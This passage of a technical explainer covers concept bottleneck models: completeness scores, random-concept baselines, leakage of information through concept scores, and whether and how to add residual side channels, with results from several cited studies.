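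| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% | 0.93 | 0.17 |

The completeness scores are all close to 0.9, but the written concepts clearly outperform random phrases only on the birds and, to a lesser extent, the actions. On CIFAR-10, their advantage is 1.7 points, not much larger than the 1.2-point standard deviation of the random result.

Wang and Paschke use a slightly different measure, the accuracy gain over random concepts divided by the random concepts' accuracy. Its maximum is low when random concepts do well. On CIFAR-10, even concepts that matched the linear classifier's accuracy would score only 6 percent.

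Concepts can beat the baseline without matching their names. For example, a list whose "hooves" score leaks the difference between horses and cows would easily beat random phrases. Accurately named concepts can also lose to the baseline if they overlap heavily, as fifty color concepts would, because fifty random directions spread out across the activations. The choice of random baseline matters too, since randomly chosen English words are less meaningless than random strings or random directions.

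### Limiting the number of effective concepts

If random concepts score well because there are many of them, limiting the number used should lower their scores. Srivastava and colleagues count the concepts with a nonzero weight for each class in a linear label predictor, then average over the classes. They call this the number of effective concepts and recommend comparing models at the same value, such as 5.

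The table shows accuracy at that limit for random directions and two types of bottleneck model. LF-CBM learns its concept scores from CLIP's similarities between images and phrases. VLG-CBM, the paper's own method, learns them from an object detector's labels for parts of an image.

| Network and dataset | Random directions | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
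| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, birds | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The cap on concepts per class works well in most rows. On the birds with ResNet-18, however, random directions were still 68.9 percent accurate and beat LF-CBM by 15 points. One likely reason is that the cap doesn't limit the total number of concepts. Each of the 200 species could use its own selection of about five of the 512 random directions, so the whole model could still draw on all 512.

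The cap does guard against misleading explanations that list only the strongest concepts. Srivastava and colleagues took bird classifiers and kept only the five largest weights for each species. This changed 0.12 percent of predictions for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the cap, and between 49 and 98 percent for three methods without it. The five strongest concepts of an uncapped model therefore reveal little about how it reaches most of its decisions.

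Wang and Paschke limit the concepts in another way, with a model that sorts an image through a tree of decisions, such as animal or vehicle, and gives each branching point its own concepts. With 60 random phrases divided among four branching points, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.2 to 76.5 percent, while written concepts still reached 91.6 percent. But with 64 random phrases at every branching point, the tree was 88.9 percent accurate, about the same as an ordinary bottleneck model with 64 phrases in all. The tree raises the number of random concepts required, but a long enough list can still produce a high score.

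Capping the number of concepts does not limit how much information a single graded score can carry. The "grass" score with ten coded values would pass any such cap, with an effective number of concepts of 1.

### Hard concepts and true labels

Converting each score to 0 or 1 removes the coded values, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The conversion takes little compute and needs no annotations. However, it also discards real differences of degree, and the table of random concepts shows that a long list of hard concepts can still be predictive without being meaningful. The model's mistakes can also leak information, as when missed hooves identified half the cows in the earlier example.

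Using annotators' labels instead removes the model's scores from the calculation, so no information can leak through them. In the digit experiment, this control correctly gives 0 for "four" and "five". Mahinpei and colleagues also tried it on a synthetic dataset with two input features and three concepts, only one of which applied to each point. Always guessing the more common task label was about 60 percent accurate, and a model that used the features directly was 99.3 percent accurate.

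| Information given to the label predictor | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% | 0.37 |
| Concept scores squeezed between 0 and 1 | 89.5% | 0.75 |
| Unbounded concept scores | 95.9% | 0.91 |

All three cases used the same concepts. More than half of the highest score came from information not in the labels, and the amount changed with a small design choice, the function applied to the scores.

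However, using true labels doesn't reveal whether the concepts are meaningless. The hard random concepts above also had true labels, which recorded the side of the cutoff each image fell on, and a hundred of them still reached a completeness of 0.58. This control therefore tests whether the scores carry information beyond the concepts, and a person still has to judge whether the concepts make sense. It also requires annotations, which are rarely available for discovered concepts.

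### Measuring leakage in bits

An analyst with true labels can also estimate the leakage itself. Both definitions above compare two amounts of mutual information, and the difference between them measures the leakage in bits. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that analysts can only estimate these amounts or use substitutes, because concept scores are usually continuous and may consist of many numbers.

The measures can miss leakage that is spread over several scores. Suppose the last digit of the "stripes" score is 0 or 1 at random, and the last digit of the "hooves" score, also 0 or 1, matches it for horses and differs from it for cows. Neither digit alone gives any information about the animal, so both scores pass the test for label leakage, but a decoder that compares the two digits can tell every horse from every cow. To detect this leakage, the analyst has to test all the scores together by estimating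 $I(Y; \hat C \mid C)$, the information that the full set of scores adds about the label once all the true concept labels are known.

They can also give false alarms. If annotators label birds only as "large" or "not large", a score that accurately tracks body size will contain more information about the species than the label does. This counts as leakage under the definition, although the extra information is about size.

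Checking whether the scores are correlated with one another is simpler, but it can miss information they share. If one score is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is 0, yet the first score determines the second. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same weakness in concept whitening, a method that trains a network to have uncorrelated concept scores. Their model passed the method's three tests of purity, but they could still predict each of three digit concepts from the activations assigned to any of the others.

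### Testing concepts apart from accuracy

Schmalwasser and colleagues evaluate the concept layer separately from task accuracy. They call it faithful if it predicts the true concept labels as well as possible on inputs from the actual task. Their main test uses synthetic images that each show one object, whose shape, color and texture determine its class among 36. Because they know the rule that links concepts to classes, they can replace the trained label predictor with an oracle that applies only this rule.

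| Labels used to train the concept layer | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, visually different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
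| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A completeness score based on the trained predictor would be about 1 in every row. The oracle shows that the named concepts would often lead to the wrong class if the model used them as their names suggest. With the object detector's labels, the oracle is hardly better than guessing, which would be right 3 percent of the time. Concept accuracy is much higher in that row, perhaps because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a layer that usually predicts "absent" is usually right.

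The oracle requires a known rule and true concept labels, which real tasks rarely have. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose two substitutes, one for each common way of training a concept layer without annotations.

If the analyst trains the layer on a separate collection of labeled images, the same concept may look different there than in the task's images. To check, the analyst trains a classifier that uses activations to tell the two collections apart and computes $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. This value had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy on the synthetic images and above 0.85 on the birds, although the bird test paired only two datasets. The method needs no concept labels from the task. However, it only detects that the collections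 differ, and a difference in background might not affect the concept.

If another model supplies the concept labels, the danger is a systematic error, such as labeling every photograph of water "boat". The third row of the table shows that random errors do little harm, because they cancel out during training. For a concept layer that is linear apart from a standard output function, Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that wrong labels leave the best solution unchanged if, for every activation $f_j$,

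$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\,f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

where $\tilde c(x)$ is the supplied label and $c^*(x)$ the true one. They therefore measure the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. Both require at least a sample of true labels. The correlation also gave a questionable ranking. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), which made the detector the preferred source of labels by this criterion, yet the model trained on the detector's labels had by far the lowest oracle accuracy.

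Another of their measures compares the direction of each learned concept vector with the direction learned from true labels. The layer trained on noisy labels had an average similarity of 0.02 but predicted 98 percent of the concepts correctly, so low similarity is weak evidence against a concept layer.

Faithfulness metrics and leakage measures detect different faults. Schmalwasser and colleagues also computed NICC, a published leakage measure, for the layers trained on true labels. The layer with perfect concept accuracy had the most leakage, 0.56, and the one trained on visually different images had the least, 0.41. A concept layer can predict every concept correctly and still pass extra information to the label predictor, so analysts need both kinds of test to rule out both faults.

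### Whether the score should certify meaning

Defenders of completeness scores can reply that the score measures whether concepts are sufficient, not whether they are meaningful. Yeh and colleagues use a separate part of their training objective, the regularizer, to favor meaningful concepts. On this view, a score of 1 is correct for the two arbitrary directions in the worked case because they are sufficient, and the regularizer is meant to reject them.

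This is a fair reading of the definition, and their method has some protection against random directions. In a layer with 512 activations per patch, the inner product between a random direction and a patch is usually between −0.1 and 0.1 when both have length 1. The regularizer gives little reward for such weak matches, and a threshold of 0.2 would set nearly all of them to 0. However, the animal experiment used a threshold of 0, which keeps the weak positive values, and the normalization step then scales them up to full size.

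The regularizer is a weaker defense for named concepts. A "hooves" vector that also separates horses from cows can lie very close to photographs of hooves, so the regularizer would not reject it. Analysts who choose the concepts in advance often don't train the vectors with the regularizer, and studies that infer completeness from a bottleneck model's accuracy don't include it. A reader who sees only η can't tell whether anyone checked the meaning of the concepts. Reporting the score of a random list of the same length, and the score from true labels where they exist, would provide much of the missing information with little extra work.

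## Deciding whether to add a residual channel

A residual channel, also called a side channel, carries information from the input to the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. It can bring a bottleneck model's accuracy close to a black-box model's, but a person can't read what passes through it, so it is worth adding only when the concepts lack information that the task needs. A low completeness score doesn't prove that they do, because the model may predict good concepts badly, or its label predictor may be too simple to combine them.

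### Splitting the accuracy gap

Suppose a task has ten equally common classes. A black-box model is 80 percent accurate and a bottleneck model with a linear label predictor is 55 percent accurate, so its completeness is 45/70, or 0.64. To find out why it is so low, the analyst trains two more label predictors on the annotators' true concept labels, one linear and one flexible, such as a small neural network.

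| Information given to the predictor | Type of predictor | Accuracy | Drop from the row above | Cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Black-box model | 80% | | |
| True concepts | Flexible | 78% | 2 points | Missing information |
| True concepts | Linear | 60% | 18 points | Linear form of the predictor |
| Predicted concepts | Linear | 55% | 5 points | Errors in predicting the concepts |

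Missing information explains only about 2 of the 25 points. The true concepts have a completeness of 68/70, or 0.97, so searching for new concepts would gain little. The label predictor should be replaced, perhaps with a small set of decision rules or a linear model that also receives products of concepts. If the linear predictor had reached 78 percent on the true concepts, the fix would be more annotations or sharper images.

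The split between the last two causes depends on the order of the rows, just as credit among concepts did before ConceptSHAP averaged over orders. Suppose a flexible predictor reaches 70 percent on the model's yes-or-no concept predictions. If the breakdown uses that row instead, prediction errors account for 8 points and the linear form for 15. Averaging the two orders gives 6.5 and 16.5. Missing information accounts for 2 points in either order.

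*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) includes part of this comparison, a linear classifier trained on the true concepts to gauge how much the concepts alone can predict. This is a sensible reference for the paper's own models, which all have linear label predictors. But as a measure of the concept list, it would give the nearly complete list in the invented case a score of only 50/70, or 0.71.

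### Tests with a known missing concept

On real data, nobody knows for certain which concept is missing. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid this problem by generating pictures of robots and choosing the rule that sorts them into two types. The rule gives weight to features such as a round head, antennae and pointy feet. A correct list has seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. A second list replaces that concept with the six foot shapes an annotator would have seen in the training pictures. The test pictures contain ten foot shapes, so 40 percent of the test robots have feet the second list can't describe.

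| Concept list | Accuracy with predicted concepts | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list, 7 concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| List with six foot shapes, 12 concepts | 77.6% | 85.7% |

Correction means giving the model the true concept values for robots whose predicted type had a reasonable chance of changing. A black-box network was 88 percent accurate. With the correct list, the bottleneck model was less accurate than the network before correction only because it predicted some concepts badly. Knees were so hard to see in the 32-by-32-pixel pictures that the detector could only guess at them. With the second list, the model was still about 2 points less accurate than the network after every concept was corrected. It was right on 77 percent of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92 percent of the rest.

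The results also show that the gap to a black-box model can understate how much is missing. After correction, replacing the foot concept lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, from 92.0 to 85.7, but the gap to the black-box network was only 2.3 points. The true labels made up for much of the loss because they include information about knees that the network couldn't get from the picture. Elbows also affect the robot's type and are on neither list. Someone who knew every feature would be right 99 percent of the time. The 2 points in the invented case above are therefore a net figure, since the true concepts may lack more than that and make up for part of the loss with details that the photographs don't show.

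Three other designs, which pass extra information from the picture to the label predictor, had mixed results with the second list. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a set of numbers, raised accuracy before correction from 77.6 to 85.8 percent. But none of the three designs beat the black-box network, even with every concept corrected. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the embeddings did contain the missing foot shape. A simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet identified it with 99 percent accuracy, but one trained on familiar feet was 30 to 90 percent accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The label predictor was trained only on familiar feet, so it made little use of this information, and extra capacity can't replace training examples of the missing cases.

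In a second benchmark, the list of concepts is complete by construction. The task is to check whether a filled-in Sudoku board is valid, and the 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. When the images had 50 pixels per cell, the concept predictions were 97.5 percent accurate, but at least one concept prediction was wrong on a quarter of the boards. At 10 pixels per cell, concept accuracy fell to 92.3 percent and that share rose to 59 percent. One wrong prediction is enough to make a valid board look invalid, so a small error rate in the concepts can greatly reduce task accuracy even when the list is complete.

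The robot results are also a reason not to drop a concept just because the model predicts it badly. When Skirzyński and colleagues stopped the label predictor from using knees, accuracy before correction rose. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, because knees were the concept that most often needed correcting.

For the true-concept rows of the table, the analyst should train new predictors instead of feeding true labels into the existing label predictor. If the existing predictor relies on leakage, feeding it true labels measures the loss of the leaked information. Skirzyński and colleagues had CLIP label the robots' concepts and trained a bottleneck model on those labels. Its accuracy fell from 71.9 to 53.6 percent when they corrected its concept predictions to the true values. It fell by a similar amount when they replaced the model's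 graded scores with its own yes-or-no answers, which changed none of its conclusions about the concepts.

### When the label predictor is too simple

The robot benchmark doesn't test the third cause, because its rule is a weighted sum, which a linear label predictor can represent. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) illustrate the third cause with the XOR of two concepts, where a linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right.

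Adding a residual channel with two numbers can raise accuracy to 100 percent. Training can make the first number 1 when only the first concept is present and the second number 1 when only the second concept is present, and the linear predictor then adds them. An analyst who judged the concept list by this improvement would conclude that a concept was missing, although the residual contains only combinations of the two concepts already on the list.

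In the invented case, a residual channel could likewise raise accuracy by up to 25 points, but only 2 of those points would come from information that the concepts lack.

Debot and Marra found the same pattern in a task where the model adds two handwritten digits, each shown in its own image. The concepts state which digit is in each image, so they are sufficient to determine the sum. Models with linear label predictors either relied entirely on the residual, which made them accurate, or did not use it and were very inaccurate. Models with neural network label predictors could be accurate without using the residual.

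A neural network is harder to interpret than a linear predictor, but some models fall in between. One model in the study chooses from a set of learned logic rules and applies them to the concepts. It also failed on the digit sums at first, although a large enough set of rules could have expressed the answer. When Debot and Marra added rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts, the model became almost perfectly accurate and hardly used the residual. This is better than adding a residual because it repairs the label predictor and people can still inspect every step.

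### Fitting a residual to what the concepts leave

If the list really does lack information and nobody can name the missing concept, a residual is a reasonable choice. It is important to fit it after the concepts. Suppose the activations are $f$, the concept scores are $Wf$, and the model adds a linear prediction from the concepts to a linear prediction from the activations:

$$\hat y = A\,Wf + B f$$

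For any matrix $D$ of the right size, replacing $A$ with $A - D$ and $B$ with $B + DW$ gives exactly the same output. If stripes should add 3 points to the score for "zebra", the stripes concept could supply all 3, or it could supply 1 and the residual 2. Both versions are equally accurate, so training $A$ and $B$ together for accuracy alone doesn't determine how much of the prediction goes through the concepts.

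Hybrid post-hoc models, a design by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, settle it by training in two stages. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how it works:

1. Train $A$ to predict the label from the concept scores alone.
2. Keep $A$ fixed and train $B$ on the original activations to predict the difference between that prediction and the true label.

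The concepts therefore account for as much as a linear predictor can get from them, and the residual accounts for the rest. The residual compensates for all three causes of a low score: missing concepts, badly measured concepts, and combinations that the linear predictor can't form. A large improvement therefore still isn't evidence of a missing concept.

Shang and colleagues' own method, Res-CBM, restricts the residual to a small number of new directions in activation space. Each batch of training images goes through the model twice. The first pass uses only the named concepts and updates their classifier. The second pass freezes that classifier and updates the new directions and the weights on them.

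The table gives accuracies on two image datasets with 10 and 100 classes, all based on the same image network:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the activations | 88.6% | 70.0% |
| Post-hoc model, 175 and 440 concepts | 80.4% | 53.8% |
| The same model with a residual (hybrid) | 87.6% | 66.8% |
| Res-CBM, 247 and 387 concepts | 88.0% | 67.9% |

The hybrid's residual closes 88 percent of the gap to the linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and 81 percent on CIFAR-100. Res-CBM does slightly better and has no unnamed residual by the end of training. It replaces the new directions one at a time with directions close to words in a large bank of candidate concepts, then retrains the remaining ones. This added "nectar" on one dataset, which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough" on another, which helped separate hawthorns from peaches.

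This works only if the candidate bank contains suitable words. On bird photographs, Res-CBM raised accuracy from 59.9 to 62.4 percent, but the linear classifier reached 72.1. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to build a bank for such finely divided classes.

The size of the remaining gap suggests how large the residual should be. When Shang and colleagues added residual directions to an existing bottleneck model on CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped improving after about 15 directions. The original model was only 1.8 points less accurate than the linear classifier in their comparison, so the residual had little accuracy to recover. An analyst can also add a few directions at a time and stop when accuracy on held-out inputs levels off. A gap of 2 points may not justify a residual, because with 1,000 test inputs it is smaller than the 4.3-point uncertainty that Hoeffding's inequality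 gives for a single accuracy.

With a residual added, the accuracy of the whole model no longer measures how complete the concept list is. A model whose only concept is "grass" could be as accurate as a black-box model if its residual were large enough, so the analyst has to score the concepts separately. This is easy with a residual fitted in stages, because the concept classifier still works when the residual is switched off.

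### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra propose a way to measure how often a finished model needs its residual. They write a prediction with a residual $z$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ and $p(z \mid x)$ describe the concepts and the residual that the model computes from input $x$, and $p(y \mid c,z)$ is the label predictor. They call this the default mode. The bottleneck mode replaces $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input, so the input can affect the prediction only through the concepts. One simple choice, if the residual is a list of numbers, is to use its average over the training data.

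The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the probability that the two modes give the same answer:

$$\text{SIS} = P_{x}\big[\,y_x = \bar y_x\,\big]$$

where $y_x$ is the default prediction and $\bar y_x$ is the bottleneck prediction. If the answers match for 600 of 1,000 photographs, the estimated SIS is 60 percent. Debot and Marra give the 95 percent confidence interval in this case as 58 to 62 percent, but Hoeffding's inequality, which they use to calculate it, gives about 56 to 64 percent. An interval as narrow as theirs would require about 4,600 photographs.

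Unlike a completeness score, the SIS measures whether the model's answers depend on the residual. Debot and Marra illustrate the difference with a score by Havasi and colleagues, which divides the information that the concepts provide about the label by the information that the concepts and the input provide together. Suppose the concepts are sufficient, but the linear label predictor gives every concept a weight of 0 and relies entirely on the residual. The information score is 1, even though the weights don't show how the concepts lead to the answer. The SIS would be low, because the bottleneck mode gives the same answer for every input.

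Just how low depends on the classes, because the SIS doesn't subtract chance agreement. If the default mode predicts "no" for 90 percent of inputs and the bottleneck mode always predicts "no", the SIS is 90 percent even though the concepts have no effect. Rescaling the SIS as in the agreement version of η would give 0. A high SIS also doesn't mean the model is accurate, since both modes can make the same mistakes. A useful report would therefore include the SIS, chance agreement and the accuracy of each mode.

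### Penalizing reliance on the residual

The same comparison can serve as a training penalty. Alongside the usual rewards for predicting the label and the concepts correctly, Debot and Marra subtract

$$\beta \cdot \text{DIV}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(\bar y \mid x)\big)$$

from the training objective. DIV measures how far apart the probabilities from the two modes are, and a larger $\beta$ pushes the model harder toward answers that it could reach without the residual.

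They tested the penalty on the digit sums and on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labeled attributes such as blond hair. On CelebA, they predicted the labels "male", "young" and "attractive", for which the remaining attributes are insufficient. To limit leakage, they passed only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor.

Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values, even on the digit sums with label predictors flexible enough to do without the residual. So a model won't necessarily use a sufficient list of concepts when it has one. With the penalty, those models became accurate and independent of the residual. On CelebA the penalty gave a range of compromises between accuracy and SIS. It also made the models respond more to corrected concepts.

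The loss of accuracy from the penalty can be small. On CelebA, the most accurate version of a model with a linear label predictor got 84.75 percent of answers right with the penalty and 84.94 percent without it. With the penalty, the largest weights for "young" belonged to concepts such as gray hair, whereas many of them belonged to unnamed residual numbers without it.

Debot and Marra also tried a version modeled on Res-CBM, in which the concept path first learns to predict the label alone and the residual then improves on its predictions. This raised the SIS only slightly. Training the residual last lets the concepts predict as much as they can, but it doesn't limit how many of their predictions the residual can overturn. Randomly switching off the residual during training raised the SIS more, but only up to the point where accuracy began to fall.

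The penalty can't add missing information or make a linear predictor compute an XOR. In those cases, pushing SIS high lowers accuracy, so it is better to find the cause of the gap before choosing $\beta$.

### Whether leakage can be benign

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is worth giving up. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in a residual channel as leakage, but argues that models with incomplete concept lists need some leakage. In his bird experiment with 22 concepts, the model with 500 unnamed numbers was 73.3 percent accurate, against 47.6 percent for the independent bottleneck model. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7 and 93.9 percent.

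He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $C$ be the true concepts and $R$ the residual information, and split the model's representation of concept $i$ into a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual part $R_i$. The conditions are

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

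where $\hat C_{-i}$ and $C_{-i}$ are the representations and true labels of all the other concepts. Sufficiency means that the residual supplies everything the concepts lack. Localization means that the information about each concept stays in the part that a person can correct.

In the animal example, stripes, hooves and grass leave out half a bit of information about the animal, so a residual that separates horses from cows satisfies sufficiency. For localization, suppose someone knows only about hooves and grass. Learning whether the animal has stripes gives them another 0.69 bits. If the residual also contains a copy of the stripes score, the stripes concept adds nothing, and correcting it may not change the prediction. If the residual contains "mane", stripes add 0.5 bits, somewhat less than localization requires, because a mane already helps to tell a zebra from a cow. A residual can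 therefore fall short of localization even if it contains no copies of the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages sufficiency with an additional loss, the model's error on the task when all its concepts have their true values. The reasoning is short. With the true concepts in place, the lowest possible average log loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

The dataset fixes the first term, so reducing the loss means increasing the information that the residual adds to the concepts. This resembles fitting the residual after the concepts, but it uses the true concepts, so the residual can't reduce the loss by correcting badly predicted ones. The argument assumes that the label predictor can represent the correct probabilities. His label predictors are linear, so the residual can still reduce the loss by supplying combinations of concepts that they can't form.

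He doesn't prove that the loss produces localization. He suggests that training favors the simplest solution, which is to leave each concept's information where the interventions put it. As evidence, he trained a network with this loss but did not train it to predict concepts, and he set 22 of its units to the true concept values during training. When these units computed their own values, they predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 percent. That is well above chance but well below the 93.9 percent of a model trained on the concepts, so localization was only partial.

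He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the label predictors. The model with both the residual and the additional loss shared 4.3 of the five on average with the independent bottleneck model. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a model with a residual but without the additional loss shared only 2.0. This is good evidence that the model with the additional loss uses the concepts in a similar way to the independent model. It is weaker evidence of how much the residual matters, because hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh the top five, as Srivastava and colleagues found in bottleneck models with no cap on the number of concepts. The SIS would test the residual's importance more directly.

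Critics of leakage object that a residual makes the explanation only partial. Debot and Marra consider any residual uninterpretable because it isn't tied to a meaning that people share. They also point out that a model can respond well to corrected concepts even when much of its answer comes from the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a prediction in any model, with or without leakage, and that experts also give partial explanations.

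The reply is right about the true label but weaker about the model's own answer. A bottleneck model that uses only yes-or-no concepts and a readable label predictor may be wrong about half the birds, but people can inspect every step from its concepts to each answer. A model with a residual is right more often, but people can't inspect all of those steps. The residual model is clearly better for a birdwatcher, but the first may be the only acceptable one for a lender who must give applicants the reasons for a refusal. A residual could carry something like the applicant's neighborhood without anyone noticing. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a general problem of neural networks and leaves them aside.

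The bird experiment also doesn't establish how much leakage is needed. Training a flexible predictor on the 22 true concepts would show how much of the 25.7-point difference between the two models could be closed only by adding a residual or new concepts.

A further difficulty is that correcting a concept usually leaves the residual as it was. If an expert changes a bird's breast color from dark to pale, a residual that encodes dark underparts still pushes the prediction the other way. Marcou and colleagues address this by modeling concepts and residual numbers as jointly normal, so that the model learns how they vary together. For one concept and one residual number, a correction moves the expected residual from $\mu_r$ to

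$$\mu_r + \frac{\text{cov}(z_c, z_r)}{\text{var}(z_c)}\,(z_c^{\text{new}} - \mu_c)$$

where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the concept and residual scores and $\mu_c$ is the concept's expected score. If the variance is 1, the covariance is 0.5 and a correction raises the concept score from −1 to 2, the expected residual rises by 1.5. Marcou and colleagues report better accuracy than competing models on datasets with concepts removed, and their models still respond to corrections. But the method works only if the residual shares some information with the concepts, which pulls against the localization condition, as "mane" did in the animal example.

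### Removing the residual from a language model

The same trade-off arises at a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built it at the company Guide Labs and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The model has a concept module between the main network and the final layer, which scores each possible token. They labeled over a trillion tokens of training text using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The module makes each token's score an exact sum of contributions, so an analyst can calculate how much comes from concepts and how much from the residual.

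Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with amounts of computation spanning three orders of magnitude. As computation increased, a larger share of the prediction went through the concepts instead of the residual. Steerling-8B itself scored within about 10 percent of the average of comparable open models on standard benchmarks, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that the concept module doesn't reduce capability much, but the scores are for the model as a whole.

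Because the scores are sums of concept and residual contributions, removing the residual makes the concept share 100 percent. If concepts contribute 6 points to a token's score and the residual contributes 2, the concept share is 75 percent. Deleting the residual raises it to 100 percent, although the concepts are no better than before. The model also loses whatever capability the residual supplied. If the correct token led its nearest rival only because of the residual, the model now chooses the wrong token.

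The share therefore needs to be reported with the drop in benchmark scores when the residual is removed. A drop of 1 or 2 points would mean the concepts nearly suffice for those benchmarks, while a drop of 20 would mean the 100 percent applies to a much weaker model than the one people use. An analyst can also count how often the most probable token stays the same without the residual, which is the SIS with zeros in place of the average residual.
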